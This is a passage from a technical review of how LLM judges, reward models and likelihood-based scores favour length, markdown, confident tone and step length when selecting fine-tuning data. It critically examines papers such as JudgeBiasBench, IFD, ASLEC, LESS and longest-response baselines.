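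| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 53% |

Both Gemini models and Claude preferred markdown much more strongly than they preferred length on the expansion pairs. Soumik states that this holds for every judge, but Llama scored +0.40 for style and +0.44 for verbosity. GPT-4o was close to neutral overall because it preferred markdown on some topics and prose on others.

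The step-by-step prompt reduced Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The same prompt made GPT-4o favour long answers more, so a developer who changes a scoring prompt to correct one preference also needs to check the other. A prompt combining step-by-step analysis with a rubric raised Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.73 and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's almost unchanged at 0.74.

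### Whether formatting helps the reader

A judge's preference for markdown is only a problem if readers don't share it. Headings help readers find one part of a long answer, and code blocks preserve a program's indentation. To check whether the judges were rewarding a real advantage, Soumik had two people choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it in 53%.

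The human check is very small. One of the two annotators was Soumik, who designed the test, and the margin of error on the 57% is about 13 percentage points. Still, both Gemini models and Claude are well above the top of that range, about 70%. Llama is only just above it at 73%, but it rated most of the remaining pairs as ties and chose prose in 3%, so the 73% understates its preference on these pairs.

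The two annotators agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They may have had different tastes, or the versions may have been similar in quality. Either way, the annotators did not share the strong preference of a judge that picks markdown 97% of the time.

The scores by topic are the best evidence in the judges' favour. Claude always preferred markdown for maths questions and had no overall format preference for creative writing, roughly as a considerate editor would. Soumik suggests that judges may prefer markdown on technical questions because it makes the answers easier to read. But each of these scores comes from only ten questions, and Soumik does not break down the human choices by topic. A judge could also have learned this preference because technical answers in its training data usually use markdown, whether or not it helps the reader.

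The annotators saw the markdown rendered as headings, bullets and bold type, while the language-model judges received the hash marks and asterisks as characters in the text. The judges therefore could not have benefited from a page that was easier to look at. Whether formatting helps the eventual user depends on the interface, since an application that shows plain text would leave the asterisks in the middle of the sentences.

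Larger collections of human votes suggest that people like some formatting. Zhang and colleagues report that the answers people preferred in LMSYS-Arena contained more bold text and lists than the ones they rejected, though the gap was usually smaller than in GPT-4's choices. People did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. As with the word counts, the answers with more formatting may also have been better in other ways.

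### Confident and hedged answers

Tone is harder to treat as mere style because it can show how sure the writer is. "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" give the same capital for Mauritania, but the second also gives the reader a reason to check. If the doubt is justified, removing the hedge makes the answer worse. A hedge on something the writer plainly knows, such as the capital of France, is closer to padding.

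People act on expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people play a trivia game about little-known capitals with help from an AI agent. The players saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the confident openings and chose to look up the answer after about 90% of the hedged ones. Plain openings, such as "The answer is", did as well as the confident ones, so an answer can gain a reader's trust without words like "certainly" as long as it expresses no doubt.

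Trust in confident wording is often misplaced. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts that mostly asked for some expression of certainty. Confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A judge that does not know the answer would therefore be right to favour confident wording a little, but this would be a poor substitute for checking, since almost half of the confident answers were wrong.

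In a later version of the game, players saw complete answers and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin gave five confidently wrong answers in the first twenty rounds, players scored lower than with a well-calibrated Marvin. Their scores stayed lower in later rounds, after his wording became reliable again.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined preference data used to train assistants and found that people were biased against texts that express uncertainty. They identify training on human feedback as a key contributor to overconfidence in language models. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalise hedging, just as it learns to reward length.

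When scoring data, a model might rate an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, making the better one less assertive and the worse one more assertive while changing as little else as it could. In the paper's example, the judge compares "0.9 is greater than 0.11" with "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9".

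Their measure counts only the pairs that a judge got right before the rewrite, so that it does not blame tone for mistakes the judge would have made anyway:

$$\text{Bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the rewrite and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the rewrite}}$$

They applied the same procedure to other features. In the table, "formatting" means attractive layout, "detail" means specific figures and technical terms, and "authority" means citations or references to experts. Each number is the bias sensitivity rate in per cent.

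| Scorer | Confident tone | Formatting | Detail | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 22.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 28.2 |
| Prometheus-7B (trained for judging) | 68.4 | 53.2 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama version, reward model) | 6.3 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
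| GRM 8B (reward model) | 28.1 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 12.4 |

A better answer with a hedge sometimes loses to a worse one with a confident tone, but how often depends heavily on the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed about one in seventeen of its correct verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored the data for AlpaGasus, changed more than a third, and Prometheus-7B changed two thirds. Formatting was a bigger problem than tone for every scorer in the table except Prometheus.

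Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the low rates of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to their ability to reason before giving a verdict. That may be part of the explanation, but Kimi-K2, which they do not list among the reasoning models, did about as well. The Skywork reward model also had low rates, although it produces no written reasoning. They attribute its low rates to larger and cleaner preference data.

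Some verdicts would have changed even without bias, because judges are not perfectly consistent. Across all twelve features in the benchmark, Claude turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Prometheus's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, a drop that inconsistency alone could hardly explain.

The rates for strong judges may also be too low. After the rewrite, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared every pair again, and the researchers kept only those in which it still chose the answer people had preferred. This removes pairs in which the rewrite changed the quality of the answers, but it also removes pairs in which the new tone led Gemini to choose the wrong answer. Of 500 pairs for confident tone, 351 remained. A judge with preferences similar to Gemini's would err less often on these pairs than on the full set.

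Two features of the design limit what it can show about hedging. It treats the answer people preferred as the better one, though that was not always the more accurate one. The rewrite also changed both answers at once, so the results cannot separate a penalty for hedging from a bonus for confidence. This matters for instruction data because a penalty for hedging would remove examples in which the assistant admits doubt, while a bonus for confidence would favour examples full of words like "undoubtedly".

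A changed verdict also requires the effect of tone to be larger than the difference in quality between the two answers. When a developer ranks thousands of single responses, many have nearly the same quality, so a small effect of tone could decide which ones fall above the cut-off. A judge with a low rate in the table could still sort similar responses by tone.

### Jargon, citations and hype

The detail column in JudgeBiasBench is the closest thing it has to a test of jargon. This test adds precise figures and complex terminology to the worse answer, as in the claim that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". Claude and Kimi-K2 changed almost none of their correct verdicts, while GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 45.5% of its own. Because the test combines figures with technical terms, it does not show which of them misled the weaker judges.

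References can also make an answer look well informed. In the comparisons of scientific answers that Hou and colleagues analysed, both people and LLM judges favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources. When variety was one standard deviation higher, an answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher with people and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher with the four LLM judges. People also preferred fewer citations overall, by 3.5 points. The LLM judges gave more credit for variety than people did, although only the human annotators could open the cited sources. Like the estimates for length, these are associations and not causal effects.

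The most elaborate test of inflated language, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and used DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by stating the claims with more certainty or stressing their novelty. Others changed the substance by removing the support for an idea, adding logical flaws or adding real information. A few combined the two, such as a flawed idea in confident language or an empty one with a grand vision. LLM judges scored each variant separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. This is closer to data scoring than asking them to choose between two answers.

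Ji and colleagues compared plain versions of strong ideas with persuasive versions of weak ones. On average, four general-purpose judges scored the strong idea higher in 55.4% of cases, but results varied widely between judges. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea higher in 94% of cases, the larger Qwen3.5-27B in 63% and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%.

A tie counts as a failure here, so the 55.4% success rate is not directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin toss. A judge that gave every idea the same score would succeed in 0% of cases, even though hype had not swayed it. One specialised reviewing model did score 0% in one setting, and Ji and colleagues think it gave every idea nearly the same score.

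The same judges did no better when the comparison was mainly about substance. Ji and colleagues also tested whether an enriched idea scored above the plain one, and the plain one above its hollow and flawed versions. The judges got the order right in 50.4% of these cases, slightly less often than when the weak idea had persuasive packaging. The two sets of pairs differ in other ways, and the hollow versions keep some persuasive language. Even so, the paper's title overstates the result. The judges often failed to tell strong ideas from weak ones, and hype does not seem to be the main reason.

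There is better evidence that style changes the scores at all. For a style $p$, Ji and colleagues define a style bias index from the scores $J$ of the styled, paraphrased and plain versions of each idea:

$$\text{SBI}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|(J_p - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\big| = \mathbb{E}\,\big|J_p - J_{\text{para}}\big|$$

The scores of the plain version cancel, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of a styled idea and an ordinary paraphrase. It averaged 0.566 points for the four general-purpose judges. Because the index ignores the sign of each difference, it would be just as high for judges that penalised hype as for those that rewarded it. Random variation in the scores also increases it.

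Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points, followed by feasibility scores, by 0.702. The change in clarity scores is not necessarily a bias, since clarity is a quality of the writing. The change in feasibility scores is more troubling, because describing an experiment with more enthusiasm does not make it easier or harder to carry out. Annotators checked 40 overconfident variants and found the scientific substance unchanged in 92.5% of them, so altered content is unlikely to explain most of the effect of that style.

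These changes were large enough to affect selection. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas by score, changing the style altered 4.6% of the top five on average and 15.9% of the top thirty. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring hardly helped. The style bias index went from 0.566 to 0.581, and the success rate against persuasive weak ideas went from 55.4% to 57.1%.

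## How length enters likelihood-based scores

Even without a judge or reward model, the formula for a likelihood-based score can favour long or short responses. Some developers keep the responses that are hard for a model to predict, because it has more to learn from them, while others keep the easy ones, because they suit the model. The same formula can therefore favour long responses in one method and short responses in another.

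### Sums, averages and perplexity

The simplest score is the summed log probability of a response's $T$ tokens, which is the negative of the SFT loss: $S(x,y) = -\mathcal{L}(x,y)$. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. A developer who keeps the responses with the highest sums will therefore tend to keep short ones.

Xia and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the examples with the highest cross-entropy, which is this sum with its sign changed, calculated over both the instruction and the response. They found that it favoured long responses but not any particular kind of instruction, so the selected data paired simple instructions with extensive answers. A Qwen2-7B model trained on 10,000 examples selected this way from OpenHermes, a dataset of about a million, averaged 54.0 on their benchmarks, compared with 57.0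 for the worst of five random selections. On WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, selecting by cross-entropy beat all five random selections (60.4 against 59.6 for the best), so favouring long responses did not always hurt.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average log probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average with its sign changed:

$$A(y \mid x) = \frac{S(x,y)}{T}, \qquad \text{PPL}(y \mid x) = e^{-A(y \mid x)}$$

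A perplexity of 4 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A higher average log-probability means a lower perplexity, so the two scores rank examples in opposite orders.

If all tokens were equally predictable, length would not affect the average. But the opening of a response is often harder to predict than the rest. Suppose that the first token has a log probability of −3 and every later token has −0.5:

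| Tokens in response | Sum | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.5 | −1.75 | 5.75 |
| 10 | −7.5 | −0.75 | 2.12 |
| 50 | −27.5 | −0.55 | 1.73 |
| 500 | −252.5 | −0.505 | 1.66 |

The short responses have a high perplexity only because the opening token makes up a larger share of them. Xia and colleagues found that short examples in real data also tended to have excessively high perplexities. The average over a short response is also noisier, since one surprising word can change it a lot. Short responses may therefore be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking.

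### Instruction-following difficulty

A response can be hard to predict because it contains rare names or odd phrasing, which says little about its value as an example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the IFD ratio to correct for this. In symbols, it is

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}, \qquad L(y \mid x) = -A(y \mid x)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the average loss when the model sees only the response. Li, Zhang and colleagues first discard examples with a ratio above 1, where the instruction made the response harder to predict and so probably does not match it. They then select the examples with the highest remaining ratios.

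*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) instead defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities, $\text{PPL}(y \mid x)/\text{PPL}(y)$, which depends on the difference between the two losses rather than their ratio. The same examples score above 1 in both versions, but the others can rank differently. If the instruction reduces one response's loss from 2.5 to 2.0 and another's from 0.8 to 0.4, the first response scores higher with the loss ratio (0.80 against 0.50), and the second scores higher with the perplexity ratio (0.67 against 0.61).

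The perplexity version makes the effect of length easier to see, because it can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right)$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much information the instruction provides about the whole response. Li, Zhang and colleagues mention that it is related to their score. Dividing it by $T$ averages it over the tokens. If an instruction provides 10 units of information about a response, the ratio is 0.61 for a 20-token response and 0.95 for a 200-token response, so the longer one ranks higher. An instruction may provide more information about a longer response, but probably not in proportion to the response's length, because the model can predict later tokens from earlier ones.

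Short instructions should raise the ratio too, since they contain less information. This may be why the instructions that IFD selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens in Xia and colleagues' test. They attribute this to the high perplexity of short examples, but that cannot be the full explanation, because a response that is hard to predict raises both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

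The examples that IFD selects from Alpaca are consistent with a preference for long responses. The most common requests among the top 5% are to write a story, generate a list and explain a concept. Among the bottom 5%, they are to rewrite or edit a sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that IFD selects instructions that need creativity and deep understanding, but these tasks also need longer answers. In addition, an edited sentence mostly repeats words from the instruction, which would lower its ratio at any length.

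Whatever the reason, the selected data worked well in a test with three human judges. A model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca won 49 of 100 comparisons against one trained on all of it, tied 25 and lost 26.

### Long steps and improbable first tokens

Some developers select the responses with the highest average log probability under the model, treating this as a measure of how natural each response is to it. They do this with reasoning data, where a response may contain thousands of tokens of working before the answer. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that this method favours responses with long reasoning steps.

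The researchers collected 20 responses to each of 800 maths problems, five from each of four reasoning models, and checked the answers so that nearly all the responses were correct. They then selected five responses per problem with each of four likelihood-based scores, computed from the probabilities of Qwen3-4B-Base, the model to be trained. With every score, the selected responses had more tokens per step than the rest, which averaged about 30.

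Wang, Miao and colleagues trace this to the first token of each step. The model could check a result, try another case or restate the problem there, so no single word is very likely. The tokens after it are easier to predict. In the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered.", the first token has a log probability of −6.69 and the average is −2.15. In a 67-token step that also opens with "But again", the first token has a log probability of −5.48, but the average is −0.41.

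The effect on a whole response follows from arithmetic. Let $Z$ be the share of tokens that begin a step, $A_{\text{first}}$ their average log probability and $A_{\text{rest}}$ the average for all other tokens. Then

$$A = Z\,A_{\text{first}} + (1-Z)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

With $A_{\text{first}} = -5$ and $A_{\text{rest}} = -0.4$, a response with 10-token steps averages −0.86, and one with 60-token steps averages −0.48. Joining short sentences into long ones could therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning.

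First tokens explain only part of the difference. Without them, the two example steps would average about −1.51 and −0.33, so two thirds of the difference would remain. The second token of the short step is also improbable (−4.38), and a short step has few probable tokens to offset it.

### Two corrections for step length

The simpler correction, ASLEC-DROP, leaves out the first token of every step and scores a response by $A_{\text{rest}}$. This discards any useful information in the first tokens. The other correction, ASLEC-CASL, keeps them and uses a regression to estimate how the average depends on their share, an approach that can also correct the scores of judges and reward models:

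$$A = \beta_1 A_{\text{first}} + \beta_2 A_{\text{rest}} + \gamma Z + \epsilon, \qquad A_{\text{corrected}} = A - \gamma Z$$

Across all the responses, $\gamma$ was −0.68. If the steps shrink from 20 tokens to 10, $Z$ rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the predicted average falls by 0.034, which the correction adds back. $\beta_1$ (0.066) is also far smaller than $\beta_2$ (0.944). The mixture equation predicts this difference simply because few tokens begin a step, but Wang, Miao and colleagues take it as a sign that first tokens should count for less.

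To test the corrections, they fine-tuned four models on the selected responses and compared them with models trained on data chosen by Local LP. Local LP, an earlier method, averages the log probabilities within each step, given the question and the previous few steps, and then averages over the steps. They report that ASLEC-DROP improved average accuracy over Local LP by 6.28 points and ASLEC-CASL by 9.08.

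These figures match the averages printed in the paper's results tables, but they are not purely gains in accuracy. The averages also include pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. For AceReason, the larger of the two datasets, the printed averages do not match the benchmark scores beside them. Recalculating them from those scores gives larger gains:

| Dataset | ASLEC-DROP, printed averages | ASLEC-DROP, recalculated | ASLEC-CASL, printed averages | ASLEC-CASL, recalculated |
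|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO-v2 (800 problems) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| AceReason (10,000 problems) | 4.1 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| Both | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

ASLEC-CASL's gains over Local LP are large, but most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding whatever was wrong with Local LP's selection rather than from better ranking. Wang, Miao and colleagues also trained models on the LIMO-v2 responses with the lowest ASLEC-CASL scores. Even these responses gave better results than Local LP's selection for all four models on all four maths tests. Training on the highest-scored responses gave an average accuracy 11.0 points above Local LP's selection, but only 3.5 points above the lowest-scored responses.

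One likely fault of the uncorrected scores is that they select data with too little variety. According to Wang, Miao and colleagues, they drew too heavily on a single source model, while the corrected scores sampled more evenly. For Qwen3-4B-Base, random sampling across the four sources reached 73.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 71.6 for Local LP. ASLEC-CASL reached 80.0, so it did more than restore the balance between sources.

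### Longer steps in shorter responses

The selected responses had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens compared with 15,400 for the unselected ones. A developer who checked only total length would conclude that the score favours shorter responses.

Wang, Miao and colleagues nevertheless found that the average log probability rose with total length when they looked at each source model separately. Tokens near the end of a response were easier to predict than those near the beginning, probably because the model had more context by then.

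The apparent contradiction comes from combining responses from different models. A DeepSeek model wrote longer steps than the others, and its responses had much higher average scores at every total length. If its responses were also shorter overall, selecting them would reduce the average length, even though longer responses from the same model scored higher.

Wang, Miao and colleagues conclude that total length matters far less than step length. Correcting for total length as well as step length changed the results little and slightly lowered most of them. However, adding total length to the regression changed the estimated effect of step length, $\gamma$. For responses from Qwen3-32B, it went from −0.529 to −0.043. The evidence that these scores select long steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how much step length contributes.

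### Length profiles of other scorers

Perplexity and related scores are also used on mixed collections, where records vary much more in length. In *MIRA*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. Their 21 sources include code documents, question-answer pairs and logs of AI agents using tools. They sampled up to 1,000 records from each 10,000-token length range and plotted the average score from four scorers.

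The perplexity score dropped sharply as records became longer. Scores from DSIR, which compares the word patterns in a record with those in a target dataset, were high for short records and collapsed for very long ones. DSIR multiplies one probability ratio per pattern, so its score can accumulate with length much as a summed log probability does. Scores from DataMan, a language model trained to rate quality, varied much less with length, but it returned no score for records beyond its input limit. Many of the agent logs exceed that limit, so a developer using DataMan could lose them regardless of quality. MIRA, the paper's own scorer, gave fairly steady scores across short and medium lengths and still worked near the length cut-off used in training.

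These profiles show only correlations, since long records often come from different sources than short ones. Wang, Du and colleagues then selected half of the corpus with each method, trained a model on each selection and tested it on coding tasks. The model trained on the perplexity selection averaged 54.7 and the one trained on the DSIR selection 59.6, both below random selection within each source (63.2). DataMan reached 63.0 and the best version of MIRA 64.2. The two scorers with the strongest length dependence did worst, but they may also have kept a poor mix of sources.

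### Gradients that favour short examples

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, also noticed that DSIR tends to select short examples, and they had to remove a similar preference from their own method. LESS starts from a few examples of a target task and looks for training data that would reduce the loss on them. It uses gradients, which are vectors that describe how the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters. If $g$ is the gradient of a training example and $g'$ that of a target example, the basic estimate of usefulness is their dot product:

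$$g \cdot g' = \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g' \rVert \cos\phi$$

The angle $\phi$ shows whether training on one example would also help with the other. But the product also depends on the size of $g$, which shrinks as responses get longer. The gradient of an example is the average of its tokens' gradients, and these partly cancel out. If each token's gradient were a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared size of the average would be

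$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Xia, Malladi and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a response are related, but a model that assumes independence reproduces the trend they measured. Averaging therefore favours short examples here, whereas it favoured long steps in the maths data.

Their remedy is to divide by the sizes of the vectors and rank examples by $\cos\phi$ alone. They tested both versions by selecting 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks and training Llama 2 7B on the result:

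| Benchmark | Random: score | Random: mean length | Raw gradients: score | Raw gradients: mean length | Normalised gradients: score | Normalised gradients: mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 46.5 | 105.4 | 47.3 | 11.3 | 50.2 | 15.1 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 52.7 | 105.4 | 52.3 | 19.7 | 56.2 | 44.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 38.9 | 105.4 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 101.2 |

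With raw gradients, the selected examples were very short for every benchmark, and models trained on them did slightly worse on TydiQA and BBH than models trained on random data. Normalising the gradients raised all three scores, and the length of the selected examples then varied with the task. For BBH, where the target examples include written reasoning, the selected examples became about as long as random ones. For MMLU, they were still about a seventh as long, which is reasonable for a test whose answers are single letters.

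## Selecting the longest responses

Length bias makes a scorer select long responses unintentionally. Researchers have also done this deliberately, by sorting a dataset by response length and keeping only the longest. This longest-response baseline needs no judge, reward model or likelihood formula, and it has often produced better assistants than selection by quality score. Some of the success of a quality score that partly measures length may therefore come from its length bias.

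### A thousand long responses

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca. They selected for length because LIMA's examples are much longer than Alpaca's, and because training on preferences tends to make a model's answers longer. They compared the result with three models fine-tuned from the same base, one on all of Alpaca, one on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest (the AlpaGasus method), and one on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples.

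The models answered 1,030 new instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 compared two answers at a time, in both orders, and scored each from 1 to 10. It preferred the longest-response model to each of the other three models. Against LIMA, the strongest of the three, the longest-response model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. PaLM-2, a Google model used as a second judge, also preferred the longest-response model.

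With PaLM-2 as the judge, the model trained on the longest responses also beat one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, winning 72.1% of comparisons and losing 9.9%. Against a model trained on the 1,000 shortest responses, it won 97.0%. The margin was smaller on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples made by rewriting Alpaca's instructions to be more complex, where training on the longest responses won 39.7% of comparisons against training on a random selection and lost 31.2%. Random Evol-Instruct examples may already be long enough that selecting for length helps less.

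Length selection did less well on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Base model and dataset | Full dataset | 1,000 best-scored | LIMA | 1,000 longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 2.74 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 3.44 | 4.32 | 2.74 | 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 3.42 | 4.91 | 6.76 | 7.13 |
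| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 3.90 | 4.87 | 5.64 | 4.80 |

Selection by score beat selection by length on Evol-Instruct (4.32 against 4.09) and with Llama-2-13B (4.87 against 4.80). The benchmark has 805 instructions, so these gaps of 0.23 and 0.07 points amount to about two instructions and less than one, respectively. The longest responses' lead over the best-scored ones in the first row is also small, at about four instructions. LIMA's lead with Llama-2-13B is larger, and GPT-4 also preferred LIMA to the longest responses for that base model in the direct comparisons.

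The longest responses also did not always give the best results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. Mistral-7B scored 5.80 when trained on the longest responses, below its scores with the best-scored examples (6.06) and LIMA (6.18). Llama-2-13B scored 5.32 with the longest responses, slightly below its score with the full Alpaca dataset (5.40). Zhao and colleagues recommend the longest responses as the default baseline for work on instruction tuning. That is reasonable because a complicated scorer should do better than sorting by length, although some of the scorers did meet that standard.

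### How the quality scorer rated them

The published scores contradict the simple explanation for AlpaGasus that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave high scores to long responses. Most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses had received only 3.5, which put them in the bottom quarter of the dataset, and very few were among the 1,000 best-scored examples.

The scorer was therefore not only measuring length. It was prompted to assess accuracy, and a long response has more room for errors. It could still give somewhat higher scores to longer responses among those of ordinary length, because the 1,000 longest are less than 2% of Alpaca. For example, it might score three sentences higher than one but still give a rambling page a lower score.

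The low scores also raise a problem for quality scoring in general. Responses that the scorer rated mediocre made better training data than those it rated excellent, at least with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. Either the scores measured accuracy poorly, or the accuracy of individual responses matters less in fine-tuning than developers had assumed.

### Tests on other datasets

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argues for the second possibility. The argument starts from a hypothesis in the LIMA paper that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style. If so, an example saying that Paris is the capital of France is of little use, because the model already knows it. A detailed response shows the model how a helpful person answers. Shen used length as a rough way to find such responses and reported the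 results as a winning score:

$$\text{Winning score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}} + 1$$

GPT-4 judged answers from Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on parts of three datasets. A score of 1 means that two models did equally well, and a score of 2 means that the first model won every comparison. The "diverse" selection in the table draws equally from 100 clusters of similar instructions.

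| Longest responses kept | Against full dataset | Against random | Against diverse | Against best-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

The longest responses won every comparison in the table, including those on Dolly, a dataset written by people. But for WizardLM, Shen first tried the 1,000 longest responses and increased the selection to the 6% in the table only after they did worse than the full dataset. This makes the 1.19 somewhat less convincing.

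WizardLM is another name for Evol-Instruct, so this failure conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, with the same base model, training on the dataset's 1,000 longest responses beat training on the full set. The training schedules may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues made 15 passes over the 1,000 examples and three over the full dataset. Shen used the same training settings for every selection, which would give a small dataset far fewer updates.

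Xia and colleagues tried selecting by length from much larger pools, OpenHermes and WildChat, after finding that more elaborate scores rarely beat random selection there. They grouped similar examples into clusters and took the longest examples from each, in proportion to its size. The table shows average scores on benchmarks of reasoning, maths, code, factual knowledge and instruction-following, none of which needs an LLM judge.

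| Base model and pool | Five random selections | Longest in each cluster | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6 to 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.8 to 54.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0 to 59.3 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5 to 59.6 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

For Llama3-8B, selecting the longest responses beat all the random selections and every other method tested, and on WildChat it even beat training on the whole pool. For Qwen2-7B, it was no better than random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts, which fits these results, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

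About two thirds of Llama3-8B's gain on OpenHermes came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. The average counts IFEval twice, under strict and loose marking, and the gain would be smaller if it were counted once.

Selecting by length has also given middling results for preference pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trained a reward model on the longest 10% of a Skywork preference dataset. The model did better than one trained on a random 10%, but clearly worse than one trained on pairs selected by the paper's own measure, which uses the difference between the two responses' rewards.

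### Does the judge just like long answers?

Models fine-tuned on long responses tend to write long answers. If GPT-4 favours length, it could prefer these models even if they are no more helpful. Zhao et al. and Shen both anticipated this objection and tested it in several ways.

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Zhao and colleagues blocked this token for the first 150 tokens in two Llama-2-7B models, one trained on all of Alpaca and one on the AlpaGasus selection. This made the two models' answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest responses, but GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still preferred that model's answers, so the judges were not just comparing length. The comparison is unfair, however, because a model that has finished its answer but cannot stop has to pad it. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 penalises blatant padding, so a judge that favours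 long, detailed answers could have shown the same preferences.

Changing the prompt is a more natural way to control length. This did not work with Llama-2-7B, but it worked with Mistral-7B when Zhao and colleagues asked for a certain number of paragraphs or for as few words as possible. The model trained on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-response model, and still lost. For the comparison with AlpaGasus, they lengthened one model's answers and shortened the other's. The longest-response model's answers were still slightly longer (158 tokens against 143), and it won again. Similar averages do not guarantee similar lengths on each instruction, but prompting is the most convincing of the length controls that rely on an LLM judge.

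Zhao and colleagues also collected 425 human preferences between answers from the longest-response model and the one trained on all of Alpaca. The longest-response model had a win rate of 71.0%. The preferences covered only 100 instructions, but even if each instruction counted as a single preference, the margin of error would be about nine points. The human study did not include AlpaGasus or LIMA, so it is not evidence that people prefer length selection to score selection or to hand-picked data. Participants were told to ignore length, but they may not have managed to.

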